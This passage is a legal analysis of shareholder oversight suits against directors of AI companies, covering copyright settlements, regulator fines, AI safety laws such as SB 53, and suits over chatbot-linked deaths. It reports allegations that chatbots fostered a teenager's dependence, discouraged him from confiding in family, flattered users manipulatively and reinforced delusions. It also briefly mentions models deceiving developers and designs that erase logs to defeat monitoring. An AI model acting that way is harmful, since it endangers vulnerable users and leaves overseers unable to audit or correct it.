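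The settlement shows how much a copyright claim can cost. It is weaker evidence that directors at other companies acted in bad faith, because they couldn't learn from it what was in their own training data. In Shapira's terms, a rival's settlement is closer to a yellow flag. A suit against the company itself is a clearer warning, especially if the company carries on as before.

The settlement also didn't end the litigation, so another large payment is possible. In March 2026 the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books, which had opted out of the settlement, sued Anthropic and much of the rest of the industry, including Google, Apple and Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). None of the nine derivative suits targets the leaders of Anthropic, the only company known to have paid so much over training data.

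This is why Newell compares the copyright suits to placeholders. Lipton suggests they may be "feelers" to see how courts respond, and expects more suits if the financial harm becomes more obvious. The objection seems right for most of the training-data claims, because a court can't make directors repay a copyright judgment that the company may never face. Some of the companies have paid to settle other cases, and Apple agreed to pay $95 million in one about Siri recordings, but those payments don't show what AI training will cost.

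A placeholder suit can still help the lawyers who file it, since they will already be in court if a large loss occurs, but it can hurt other shareholders. In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a federal court's dismissal of a suit over alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican business blocked a similar suit in Delaware, even though the Delaware plaintiffs had spent years getting company records first. Rosen's lawyers based their Apple investigation on public material such as filings, press releases and media reports. If a judge dismisses an early complaint with little evidence behind it, shareholders who later obtain revealing board minutes may be blocked from suing over the same conduct.

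### Apple and Microsoft are not Delaware companies

Apple is incorporated in California and Microsoft in Washington. The other five companies are incorporated in Delaware.

California law could help the plaintiff in the Apple case. In California, a company's charter can't protect a director from liability for reckless disregard of duty if the director "was aware, or should have been aware" of a risk of serious injury to the company, or for an "unexcused pattern of inattention that amounts to an abdication" of duty. Delaware's bad-faith test is harder for plaintiffs to meet, so a careless director may be easier to hold liable at Apple than at Alphabet.

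Rosen still has to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile, and California courts generally follow Delaware's approach to that question. California law also lets directors rely in good faith on officers, lawyers and committees, which would make Apple's legal review of its data important again.

Washington courts often look to Delaware decisions too, but don't have to follow them. A ruling on Apple or Microsoft would therefore not change Delaware law. Even in a case about Adobe or Alphabet, a federal court would only be predicting how Delaware's own courts would rule, and those courts could disagree.

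### Chatbot deaths, agent break-ins and catastrophic risk

None of these nine suits, the latest from November 2026, concerns a death linked to a chatbot, an AI agent that broke into another company's systems, or a board's handling of catastrophic risk. Writing about the Adobe case, The D&O Diary argued that suits over privacy, discrimination and personal injury could lead to claims against directors, as copyright suits have.

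Shareholder suits against boards may take time to appear. Rosen sued Apple's leaders 11 months after authors first sued the company. The gap was nearly three years at Microsoft and more than three at Alphabet. At that pace, it would be early to expect such suits over the agent break-ins of 2026.

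## Does a regulator's fine strengthen an oversight claim, and do AI safety laws change which risks count?

A fine usually strengthens an oversight claim because it supplies much of what the copyright suits lack. A shareholder can point to a binding law that the regulator believes the company broke, and to the exact sum the company paid. The investigation may also show what managers knew and when.

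But a fine doesn't show that directors acted in bad faith, as AmSouth's shareholders learned in *Stone*. Shareholders still have to connect the violation to the board. In September 2025, Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, let two oversight suits proceed after the plaintiffs made that connection in different ways.

### Regions Bank knew and waited

For three years, Regions Bank charged overdraft fees to customers who had enough money in their accounts when they made a purchase. The bank processed some transactions late, and by then other payments could have emptied the account. In September 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found the fees illegal. Regions agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Delaware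 chancellor declines to dismiss lawsuit against Regions Bank board members* (2025). A shareholder then sued to recover the whole $191 million from the people who had run the bank.

The CFPB found that Regions knew regulators had penalized similar fees elsewhere, and that the bank kept charging its own while it looked for revenue to replace them. McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, relied on those findings when she considered why the directors had waited.

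The shareholder also needed a warning that had reached the board. The strongest came in November 2019, when Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel, sent Regions a draft lawsuit. Lee claimed that the bank had fired him for objecting to the fees, and that executives wouldn't stop charging them until they had a plan to replace the lost revenue. Regions settled with Lee and hired a law firm to investigate. In December the head of the audit committee told the board that changes to the fees would take 14 to 18 months. The bank stopped charging the fees in July 2021.

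The directors argued that they had merely been slow, since they had resolved to change the system before Lee's complaint arrived. McCormick replied that "delay can be intentional", and that a board which knowingly puts off ending illegal conduct may be acting in bad faith. The board had also hired lawyers, but McCormick couldn't tell whether it had followed their advice, because Regions had blacked out that advice in the records it gave the shareholder.

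McCormick found that nine of the fourteen directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, which was enough for the suit to proceed. In December 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*. The directors can still win. McCormick thought they had made good points about Lee's credibility, but she couldn't weigh those points at that stage.

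She refused to treat it as a red flag that other banks had paid hundreds of millions of dollars over their overdraft practices, or that two senators had written to Regions about the fees. She thought the public record could support an inference about what the board understood, but nothing more. The senators had asked for information and for leniency during the pandemic, and hadn't accused Regions of breaking the law. This suggests that one internal complaint naming the law and the violation could help a shareholder's case against an AI company more than years of public criticism or a rival's fine.

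### Teligent's directors were never properly told

The second case involved a regulator's findings but no fine. Teligent, a New Jersey generic drug maker, received nine letters from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2016 and 2021 about problems at its main plant. By 2019 the FDA considered the plant's condition unacceptable and could withhold approval of new drugs made there. Teligent filed for bankruptcy six weeks after the last letter.

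Despite these facts, McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, dismissed the red-flags claim against the directors. Managers had decided what to tell the board about the FDA and how to word it. Before a board meeting in September 2016, the chief executive suggested adding a slide about a recent inspection. The chief scientific officer disagreed, and wrote that "we need to be aligned on what we say". The minutes record no discussion of FDA problems until November 2017, when the chief executive told directors that he didn't expect the latest inspection to affect future approvals. McCormick couldn't infer that the directors had seen a serious warning and ignored it.

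The same facts supported a reporting-system claim. No board committee was responsible for FDA compliance, and no rule required managers to report on it. The minutes of thirty audit committee meetings never mention it. McCormick called this "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". She also allowed a red-flags claim against the two executives, who had seen the letters and allegedly failed to pass them on.

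The plaintiff had advantages that most shareholders lack. As a bankruptcy administrator suing in the company's name, he could read managers' emails and didn't have to show demand futility. A shareholder with only the board minutes would probably never have found the exchange about the slide, but could have seen that the minutes were silent. In August, McCormick (2026), again in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, let the defendants seek an early judgment only on whether parts of the suit came too late. She was "far from convinced" that their other arguments could avoid a trial.

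### Facebook's fine, from penalty to settlement

The Facebook case shows what can follow a very large fine, and how little of the money a company may recover. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to stop deceiving users about their control over their data. It later emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. The penalty, which the FTC (2019) called "record-breaking", was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

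The older order probably mattered as much to the shareholders as the fine did. Facebook had to give copies of the order to its directors and officers, so the board could hardly claim not to know about it. When shareholders asked for company records, the judge distinguished a failure to ensure compliance with positive law from normal business risks, according to Morris James' *Chancery Sustains Stockholder Inspection Demands to Investigate*. In May 2023 another Delaware judge, Travis Laster, refused to dismiss the resulting suit, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023).

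The trial began on July 16, 2025. It was the first trial of an oversight claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled on the second day, before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had to testify. In November they disclosed that the settlement was $190 million, all of it from directors' insurance. The shareholders had sought $8 billion, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. Their lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of the settlement, or $57 million. The court had approved the deal by April 2026, almost seven years after the fine.

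The company therefore recovered less than 4 percent of what it had paid the FTC. That money also settled claims beyond poor oversight. Shareholders alleged that directors had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, as Claims Journal (2025) reported, and some accused him of insider trading. The defendants denied all the claims, and the settlement doesn't show which one worried them most.

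### Fines on AI developers

No fine on an AI developer over its AI has come close to Facebook's. The best known is the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in late 2024. The authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and hadn't told people enough about it. It also faulted the company for failing to report a March 2023 data breach and for not checking users' ages.

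OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the period, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). The fine was roughly 0.4 percent of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2024, which was about $3.7 billion according to press reports.

A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary by the time Italy imposed the fine, and under EU rules that made the Irish regulator responsible. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

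Other fines have also been small for the companies involved, or have fallen on smaller companies:

- France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024, partly because Google had trained its Bard chatbot on news publishers' content without telling them. Google didn't contest the facts. The fine was less than 0.1 percent of its parent company's revenue for the previous year.
- Italy fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025.
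- Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, received a €20 million penalty that Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) compares with OpenAI's.

The annulment removed the loss an OpenAI shareholder might have tried to recover, but the case still serves as a warning, because OpenAI's directors have good reason to know that a regulator considered the company's use of personal data illegal. If Ireland reached the same conclusion and imposed a larger fine, the Italian findings could become evidence that the board had known of the problem for years.

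Regulators have also changed AI companies' conduct without fining them. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI to add a privacy notice and age checks within weeks, and Irish regulators got X to stop using certain European posts to train its Grok chatbot. These changes may serve the public better than a fine would, but they give a shareholder much less to sue over.

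### The laws aimed at catastrophic risk

All the fines above concern privacy or publishers' rights. Three newer laws deal with the largest dangers from the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
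| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure models against theft | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

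A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The incidents these developers must report include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries that cover models used only internally, so this duty can begin before a product launch.

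A developer can show that it complies with the EU rules by signing a code of practice, which also requires a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while California requires developers to publish theirs.

Enforcement has barely begun. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The state has sued OpenAI, and the later section on the agent break-ins of 2026 covers that case.

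The EU has also brought ChatGPT under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported on August 31 that OpenAI had four months to comply. The company must assess and reduce risks involving illegal content, users' well-being and public security. Those duties fit lesser incidents better than catastrophes, but a shareholder can still cite them as binding law.

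### From business risk to legal compliance

Before these laws, a board that spent little on preventing an AI catastrophe was mostly taking a business risk, as in *Citigroup*, and the company's safety promises were voluntary.

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable. If a developer's framework promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons before release, and the company skips the test, it has broken California law even if the model turns out to be harmless. The shareholder no longer has to persuade a judge that the board should have worried about biological weapons. It may be enough to show that the board should have monitored whether the company obeyed a law that directly regulates its main product.

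Delaware case law allows for this argument. In the Teligent ruling, McCormick pointed out that the Supreme Court in *Marchand* required a reporting system for a company's "central compliance risks", and that some of these may not be mission-critical. For a company that mainly develops frontier models, breaking a law that regulates those models is a good candidate for a central compliance risk.

The case would resemble Teligent if nobody had to tell the board whether the company was following its framework. It would resemble Regions if the safety team told the directors about the skipped test and they kept selling the model through a profitable quarter before running the test. A claim like the one in Regions would be easier to win if the minutes recorded the reason for the delay, but few boards would be careless enough to record it.

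*The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post about AI systems that can improve their own ability to improve themselves, gives the most detailed version of this argument. It maps Delaware's oversight duties onto SB 53 and concludes that governing such systems is now a matter of legal compliance for companies the law covers. The case would be strongest if advisers warned directors that a design would make a system impossible to monitor, and the directors went ahead without demanding controls. A design that erased logs would be an example, because managers would have nothing left to audit or report.

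According to the post, a missed report to California would be one fact among many and wouldn't prove bad faith. A company below the computing threshold would have no SB 53 duties, so a shareholder would have to base the case on what its board knew.

The post seems too generous to directors when it finds a bad-faith problem if a board heard about SB 53 and ignored it, but not if the board's lawyers never mentioned the law. The Blue Bell and Teligent directors faced claims largely because nobody had kept them informed. A board that never arranged to hear about the main safety law governing its product could face similar claims.

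The argument also has a limit, because SB 53 makes the procedures for managing catastrophic risk a compliance matter but leaves much of the judgment about the risk itself a business matter. The law requires a company to explain how it manages catastrophic risk and to do what it has promised, but doesn't set a maximum level of danger. A board could receive an honest assessment, follow the framework exactly and still release a model that most experts consider too risky. That decision would probably remain a business risk.

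### Are the penalties large enough to matter?

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than the losses in successful oversight suits. The maximum penalty is $1 million, while Regions paid about $191 million. If plaintiffs' lawyers received 20 percent of a $1 million recovery, their $200,000 fee wouldn't pay for much litigation. It would also be odd to call a $1 million penalty a corporate trauma at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

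The objection is convincing for a state penalty on its own. It is weaker for the EU rules, under which a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million. The penalty also may not be the only loss. Teligent's trauma was bankruptcy, and an AI company that broke a safety law might have to withdraw a model or pay the people it harmed. Courts also have not required the loss to threaten the company's survival. Regions paid $191 million, about 0.1 percent of its assets, and McCormick treated that as a corporate trauma without discussing its relative size.

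A small penalty could also matter later, as a warning. If California penalized a developer for skipping security tests and thieves then stole its model, shareholders could argue that the board had known about the weakness. An SB 53 violation would help shareholders most when the later loss came from the danger that the framework was meant to control. A penalty for skipping a biological weapons test, for example, would do little for shareholders suing over a data breach.

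### Can a board comply on paper?

A board could protect itself by creating a safety committee, scheduling regular reports and keeping good minutes, without making anything much safer. The best evidence for this objection is a Delaware ruling from August 14, 2026, on a second round of litigation over Boeing.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Federal inspectors then identified 97 alleged violations of manufacturing rules. Shareholders brought a red-flags claim against 25 current and former directors and officers. Their 95 pages of allegations drew heavily on the board's own safety reports, some of which described record-keeping violations that had continued for years.

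Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the suit. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by the law firm partners Yim, Cohen and Weiden, explains that she saw the reports mainly as evidence that the monitoring system worked. "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is," she wrote. Two committees oversaw safety, and the board discussed it at every meeting. She treated the directors' response to what they learned as a business decision, even when the reports concerned violations of law.

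Yim and colleagues think the ruling takes a narrower view of directors' liability than *Brewer* did, but the facts were also different. Boeing's board had spent years trying to fix the company's safety problems after the two earlier crashes, and Zurn saw no sign that it had chosen to keep breaking the law. The Regions directors had allegedly kept illegal fees in place to protect revenue. The two rulings suggest that a board with a working system faces little risk of liability for violations it is trying to stop, even if its efforts are failing.

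AI companies may have an even easier time, because their own frameworks define much of what SB 53 requires of them. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

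The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, not what they did. But an oversight claim depends on the wording. A company that promises only to consider pausing can easily keep that promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework. SB 53 may make this worse by discouraging specific promises, since each one creates a new way to break the law. A company can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

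Paper compliance still has some value. A committee that receives regular reports may learn of violations, and after Regions, directors who knew of a clear violation and let it continue would risk liability. That gives boards a reason to stop known violations quickly, and it gives executives a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

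## Could settlements over chatbot-related deaths support a claim against directors?

They could, but a settlement, like a fine, would show only that the company lost money. A shareholder would still have to connect that loss to the board. Families, shooting victims and state governments have filed dozens of suits, many of which allege that AI companies had warnings about users' safety. None of these suits is against a board, and the companies have kept the terms of the few known settlements secret.

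### The cases so far

| Case | Filed | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Federal court, Florida | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | State court, San Francisco | One of a group of 33 suits, December 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | Late 2025 | Federal court, San Francisco | Judge refused to halt the case, April 2026 |
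| *Gavalas v. Google* | March 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | Complaint |
| 37 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting | April and September 2026 | Federal court, San Francisco | Complaints |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | June 2026 | State court, Florida | Complaint |
| Eight other states' suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | State courts | Complaints |

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let much of the suit go ahead. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) goes through her ruling claim by claim. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a product subject to product liability law and that Google was liable as a component maker.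 She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

According to press reports, the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. In one of the other cases, *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, the two sides told the court they had an agreement in principle. The amounts are not public.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the complaint describes months of conversations in which ChatGPT made Adam dependent on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), they all accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously eager to please.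 In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge grouped the state suits over the objection of Adam's father and paused them until a new judge could take charge. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers had predicted 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to take years. The group had no publicly reported trial date at the start of December.

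*Lyons* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate has sued separately in state court, and OpenAI asked the federal judge in *Lyons* to defer to that case. The judge refused, as Hagens Berman's *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation* explains, but didn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make the most specific claim about what OpenAI knew. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators thought she was a credible threat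 and recommended telling the police, but that senior staff overruled them. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

The 30 suits filed in September blame the decision not to alert the police on the team under Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public relations and policy work, and allege that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. OpenAI says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and denies that public relations played any part. Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

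In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. The state is suing under its consumer protection law and for public nuisance, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued in October make similar claims and also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The state suits could matter more to a shareholder than the families' suits, because the states accuse the company of breaking statutes.

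### How harm to people becomes a claim about directors

The best recent guide is *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, a case about the real estate company eXp World Holdings. Women who worked as its agents said that two of its top earners had drugged and raped colleagues at company events. Shareholders then accused the directors of doing almost nothing about it. In January 2026, McCormick (2026) refused to dismiss the claims against the directors.

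The complaint describes increasingly obvious warnings. Agents began reporting assaults in September 2020. A month later, one of them sent an eleven-page memo to executives, including a member of the board. By April 2022, another director had heard from 20 agents. She sent her colleagues the company's outside lawyers' advice to commission an independent investigation. Instead, the board had five employees investigate, and the minutes do not record what she told the board. Little changed until four agents sued the company in 2023.

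McCormick held that sexual misconduct can cause a corporate trauma, even though the people it hurts most are not shareholders. One of the lawsuits against eXp had ended in a settlement with secret terms, so a shareholder can sometimes get past a motion to dismiss without knowing what a company paid.

She contrasted the case with McDonald's, where directors had also learned of sexual harassment but had taken many steps to deal with it, so the oversight claim against them failed. That also ended the claim against the officer, because the shareholders could no longer show demand futility.

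Another judge on the same court had taken a narrower view six weeks earlier. In *Credit Glory*, an officer's sexual harassment had cost the company about $1.6 million, and a shareholder wanted him to repay it. The judge dismissed the claim, partly because employment law already covers harassment. Directors of a chatbot company could similarly argue that product liability law already covers user deaths. McCormick answered that the eXp case concerned a cover-up and ignored warnings, not the harassment itself. A claim over user deaths would also concern ignored warnings, so it looks more like eXp than *Credit Glory*.

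The suit against Uber's board shows how such a claim can arise from thousands of separate injuries. In June 2026, shareholders led by a Detroit pension fund accused Uber's leaders of ignoring repeated warnings about sexual abuse by drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Board Sued Over Alleged 'Serial' Compliance Failures, Sexual Abuse Lawsuits* (2026). Thousands of passengers had already sued the company, which had lost the first two test cases, according to Daily Journal's *Uber board sued by shareholders over sexual assault liability and compliance risks* (2026).

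Unlike the training-data plaintiffs in the Apple case, the Uber shareholders had also seen internal documents. *Derivative Suit Alleges Uber is a Serial Compliance Offender* (The D&O Diary, 2026) reports that the suit's "Board Culpability" section is almost entirely blacked out, so the public can't assess what those documents prove. No court had ruled on the suit when these accounts appeared, so it shows how shareholders can build such a claim but not whether it would succeed.

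### Building the claim

Suppose a chatbot company has settled several suits over users' deaths, and a shareholder wants the directors to repay the money.

User safety is probably mission-critical if the chatbot is the company's main product. The argument from *Marchand* applies easily, since a company that sells conversation depends on people trusting its chatbot to talk to them and their children. The argument is harder to make at a company with many other products. A shareholder there could instead call user safety a central compliance risk, but would need to cite a law. One candidate is California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It came too late for the deaths of 2025, and lawyers could dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

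The shareholder would next ask for minutes and board materials from before and after each death, to find out what the board received. If these records never mention self-harm, and no committee was responsible for overseeing that risk, the shareholder has part of the basis for a claim that the board had no system for reporting it. If they contain regular safety reports, the claim has to be that directors ignored red flags, and the reports become the evidence. If managers kept serious warnings from the board, as in the Teligent case, the managers may be easier to sue than the directors.

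Not all of the alleged warnings would count for much:

- The internal objections to GPT-4o, if the plaintiffs are right about them, came before the deaths and concerned the trait that the families blame. They would be strong evidence if they reached the board.
- The recommendation to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account was very specific, but it concerned one user. The shareholder would also struggle to name a law that required OpenAI to follow it. A former OpenAI investigator told Bond that companies are largely left to regulate themselves.
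- Each new lawsuit is a warning about the next death. The Raines sued in August 2025. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family is now suing OpenAI, died the following April. If a board took no action between two such dates, its lawyers could hardly say that nobody had told it.
- A settlement by a rival is a yellow flag, for the same reason as in the copyright cases.

The warning also has to match the harm. The judge in *Lyons* said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. He was discussing product liability, but a judge in an oversight case could reason the same way. A board that had heard only about suicides might not have been on notice that a user would kill someone else.

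The last step is to show the loss, which could include settlements, legal fees, penalties and the cost of withdrawing a model. Confidential settlement terms make the loss hard to estimate before filing, although minutes of the board meeting that approved a settlement might include the amount. The shareholder could then file that amount under seal.

### Alphabet and OpenAI

Alphabet is the easier company to sue. Its shares trade publicly, so almost anyone who held them at the right time could be the plaintiff. A plaintiff could also plausibly argue that the harm followed a warning. Judge Conway kept Google in the Garcia case in May 2025. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide that October, and his father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot had drawn him into a delusional world.

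But the Garcia case was about another company's app, so it was weak evidence of whether Gemini was dangerous. It isn't public whether Google paid any part of the January settlements. Any likely amount would be tiny for Alphabet, and Gemini is only one of its many products. Unless internal records show that someone warned the board about Gemini specifically, a suit now would probably fail.

The allegations against OpenAI are more damaging, but a suitable plaintiff would be harder to find. OpenAI is a private company, so the plaintiff would have to be an investor or a current or former employee, and many of them would rather protect the value of their shares. A shareholder usually must also have owned stock when the alleged wrong took place. OpenAI adopted its present corporate form in October 2025, after Adam Raine's death and after its systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, so the defendants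 could dispute whether a shareholder meets that requirement.

OpenAI's structure raises a second problem. Investors own shares in OpenAI Group, but Florida says the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation sets the safety policies, so OpenAI Group's directors could try to blame the Foundation's board. OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people the business affects. Delaware lets only holders of at least 2 percent of a private company's shares sue over that balance, a stake worth $17 billion at the $850 billion valuation in Florida's complaint. An oversight claim probably avoids this rule because it relies on the ordinary duty of loyalty.

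OpenAI has had a board-level safety committee since 2024, so a shareholder would struggle to claim that it had no reporting system at all. A claim that directors ignored red flags looks stronger, at least against Altman. He is a director, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say he approved the decision not to call the police. Even if they prove it, his knowledge wouldn't automatically count against the other directors, so the shareholder would need records showing that they knew too.

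The claim also requires a loss to the company. OpenAI isn't known to have settled any of the death cases, so a shareholder who followed the example of Uber's shareholders would wait for the first verdicts in San Francisco.

### What the directors would say

The directors' best defense is that they responded. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult user choose someone ChatGPT can alert if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. That defense worked for McDonald's directors and for the directors in the second Boeing case. It would be weaker if the records showed that the board had delayed a safeguard to keep usage up, as the Regions directors allegedly delayed acting to keep fees.

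The eXp board did investigate, but Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) interprets the case as a warning that a superficial response may not be enough. It advises boards to use outside investigators for credible allegations of serious misconduct.

As in the copyright cases, the law on chatbots is unsettled, which makes bad faith harder to show. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside the stricter rules for products. Conway's ruling on Character.AI was an early one by a single trial judge, and an appeals court might decide that chatbot output is protected speech. The uncertainty helps directors less with the states' claims, because laws against misleading consumers are old and fairly clear.

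Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that a chatbot caused a death, because people who die by suicide often have several serious problems at once, and shooters make their own decision to kill. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If such arguments succeed, the company pays little beyond legal fees, and the shareholder has almost nothing to recover. But if the company settles, it has lost money whether or not the chatbot caused the death. The causal question in the oversight suit is then whether better monitoring by the board would have avoided that loss.

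Finally, the settlements may be small relative to OpenAI's value. If OpenAI paid a hypothetical $10 million in each of the 33 grouped suits, the total would be $330 million, or about 0.04 percent of the company's $850 billion value. That would hardly worry its investors, but it would be more than Regions paid over its overdraft fees and enough to interest a plaintiffs' lawyer.

### What a board would have to watch

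A board that wanted to protect itself from such a suit would start with self-harm detection. It would ask how often the system misses users in danger, whether it gets less reliable over a long conversation, and what testers found before each release. It would also ask for a report on every death that a family or the police had linked to the product, including what the chatbot wrote and what the company changed.

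Age checks would come next, since many of the plaintiffs are parents and the states accuse OpenAI of doing too little to find out which users are children. A useful report would estimate how many children get past the checks, because counting only blocked accounts would make a weak system look effective.

The Tumbler Ridge allegations concern how a company escalates dangerous conversations. The board would need to know how many accounts investigators wanted to report to the police, how many of those recommendations managers rejected, and who rejected them. The eXp ruling is a reason to give investigators a way to reach the directors without going through the executives who overruled them.

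Escalating more conversations has drawbacks. Most people who write about violence or suicide will not act on it, and some would stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they expected a call from the police. OpenAI says it tries to balance warning signs against users' privacy. Delaware law doesn't specify how directors should weigh the two, and they would be fairly safe from liability with either a cautious or a permissive policy if they had looked at the evidence and chosen in good faith.

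## Why do data breaches and failed AI launches make weak oversight claims?

Courts also defer to directors' honest choices after most data breaches and failed products. Either can cost a company a lot of money, but the company usually hasn't broken a law. In a data breach, outsiders commit the crime, and selling a disappointing product isn't a crime. Without a broken law, a shareholder has little evidence that the directors acted in bad faith.

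### Marriott bought a breach

In September 2016 Marriott completed its $13 billion purchase of Starwood, a rival hotel group. Hackers had been inside Starwood's network since July 2014, and nobody noticed them until two years after the purchase. When Marriott announced the breach in November 2018, it said the hackers had accessed the personal data of about 500 million guests, including passport numbers and payment card details. Its shares fell more than 12 percent over the next few weeks. All fifty state attorneys general opened investigations, and the UK's data regulator later fined the company £18.4 million.

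A St. Louis firefighters' pension fund sued Marriott's leaders. One of its best facts was that, before Marriott bought Starwood, the directors had ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016 but hadn't ordered any specific check of Starwood's security. But the fund sued more than three years after the purchase, which was too late for that claim, so the case depended on what the directors did after the purchase.

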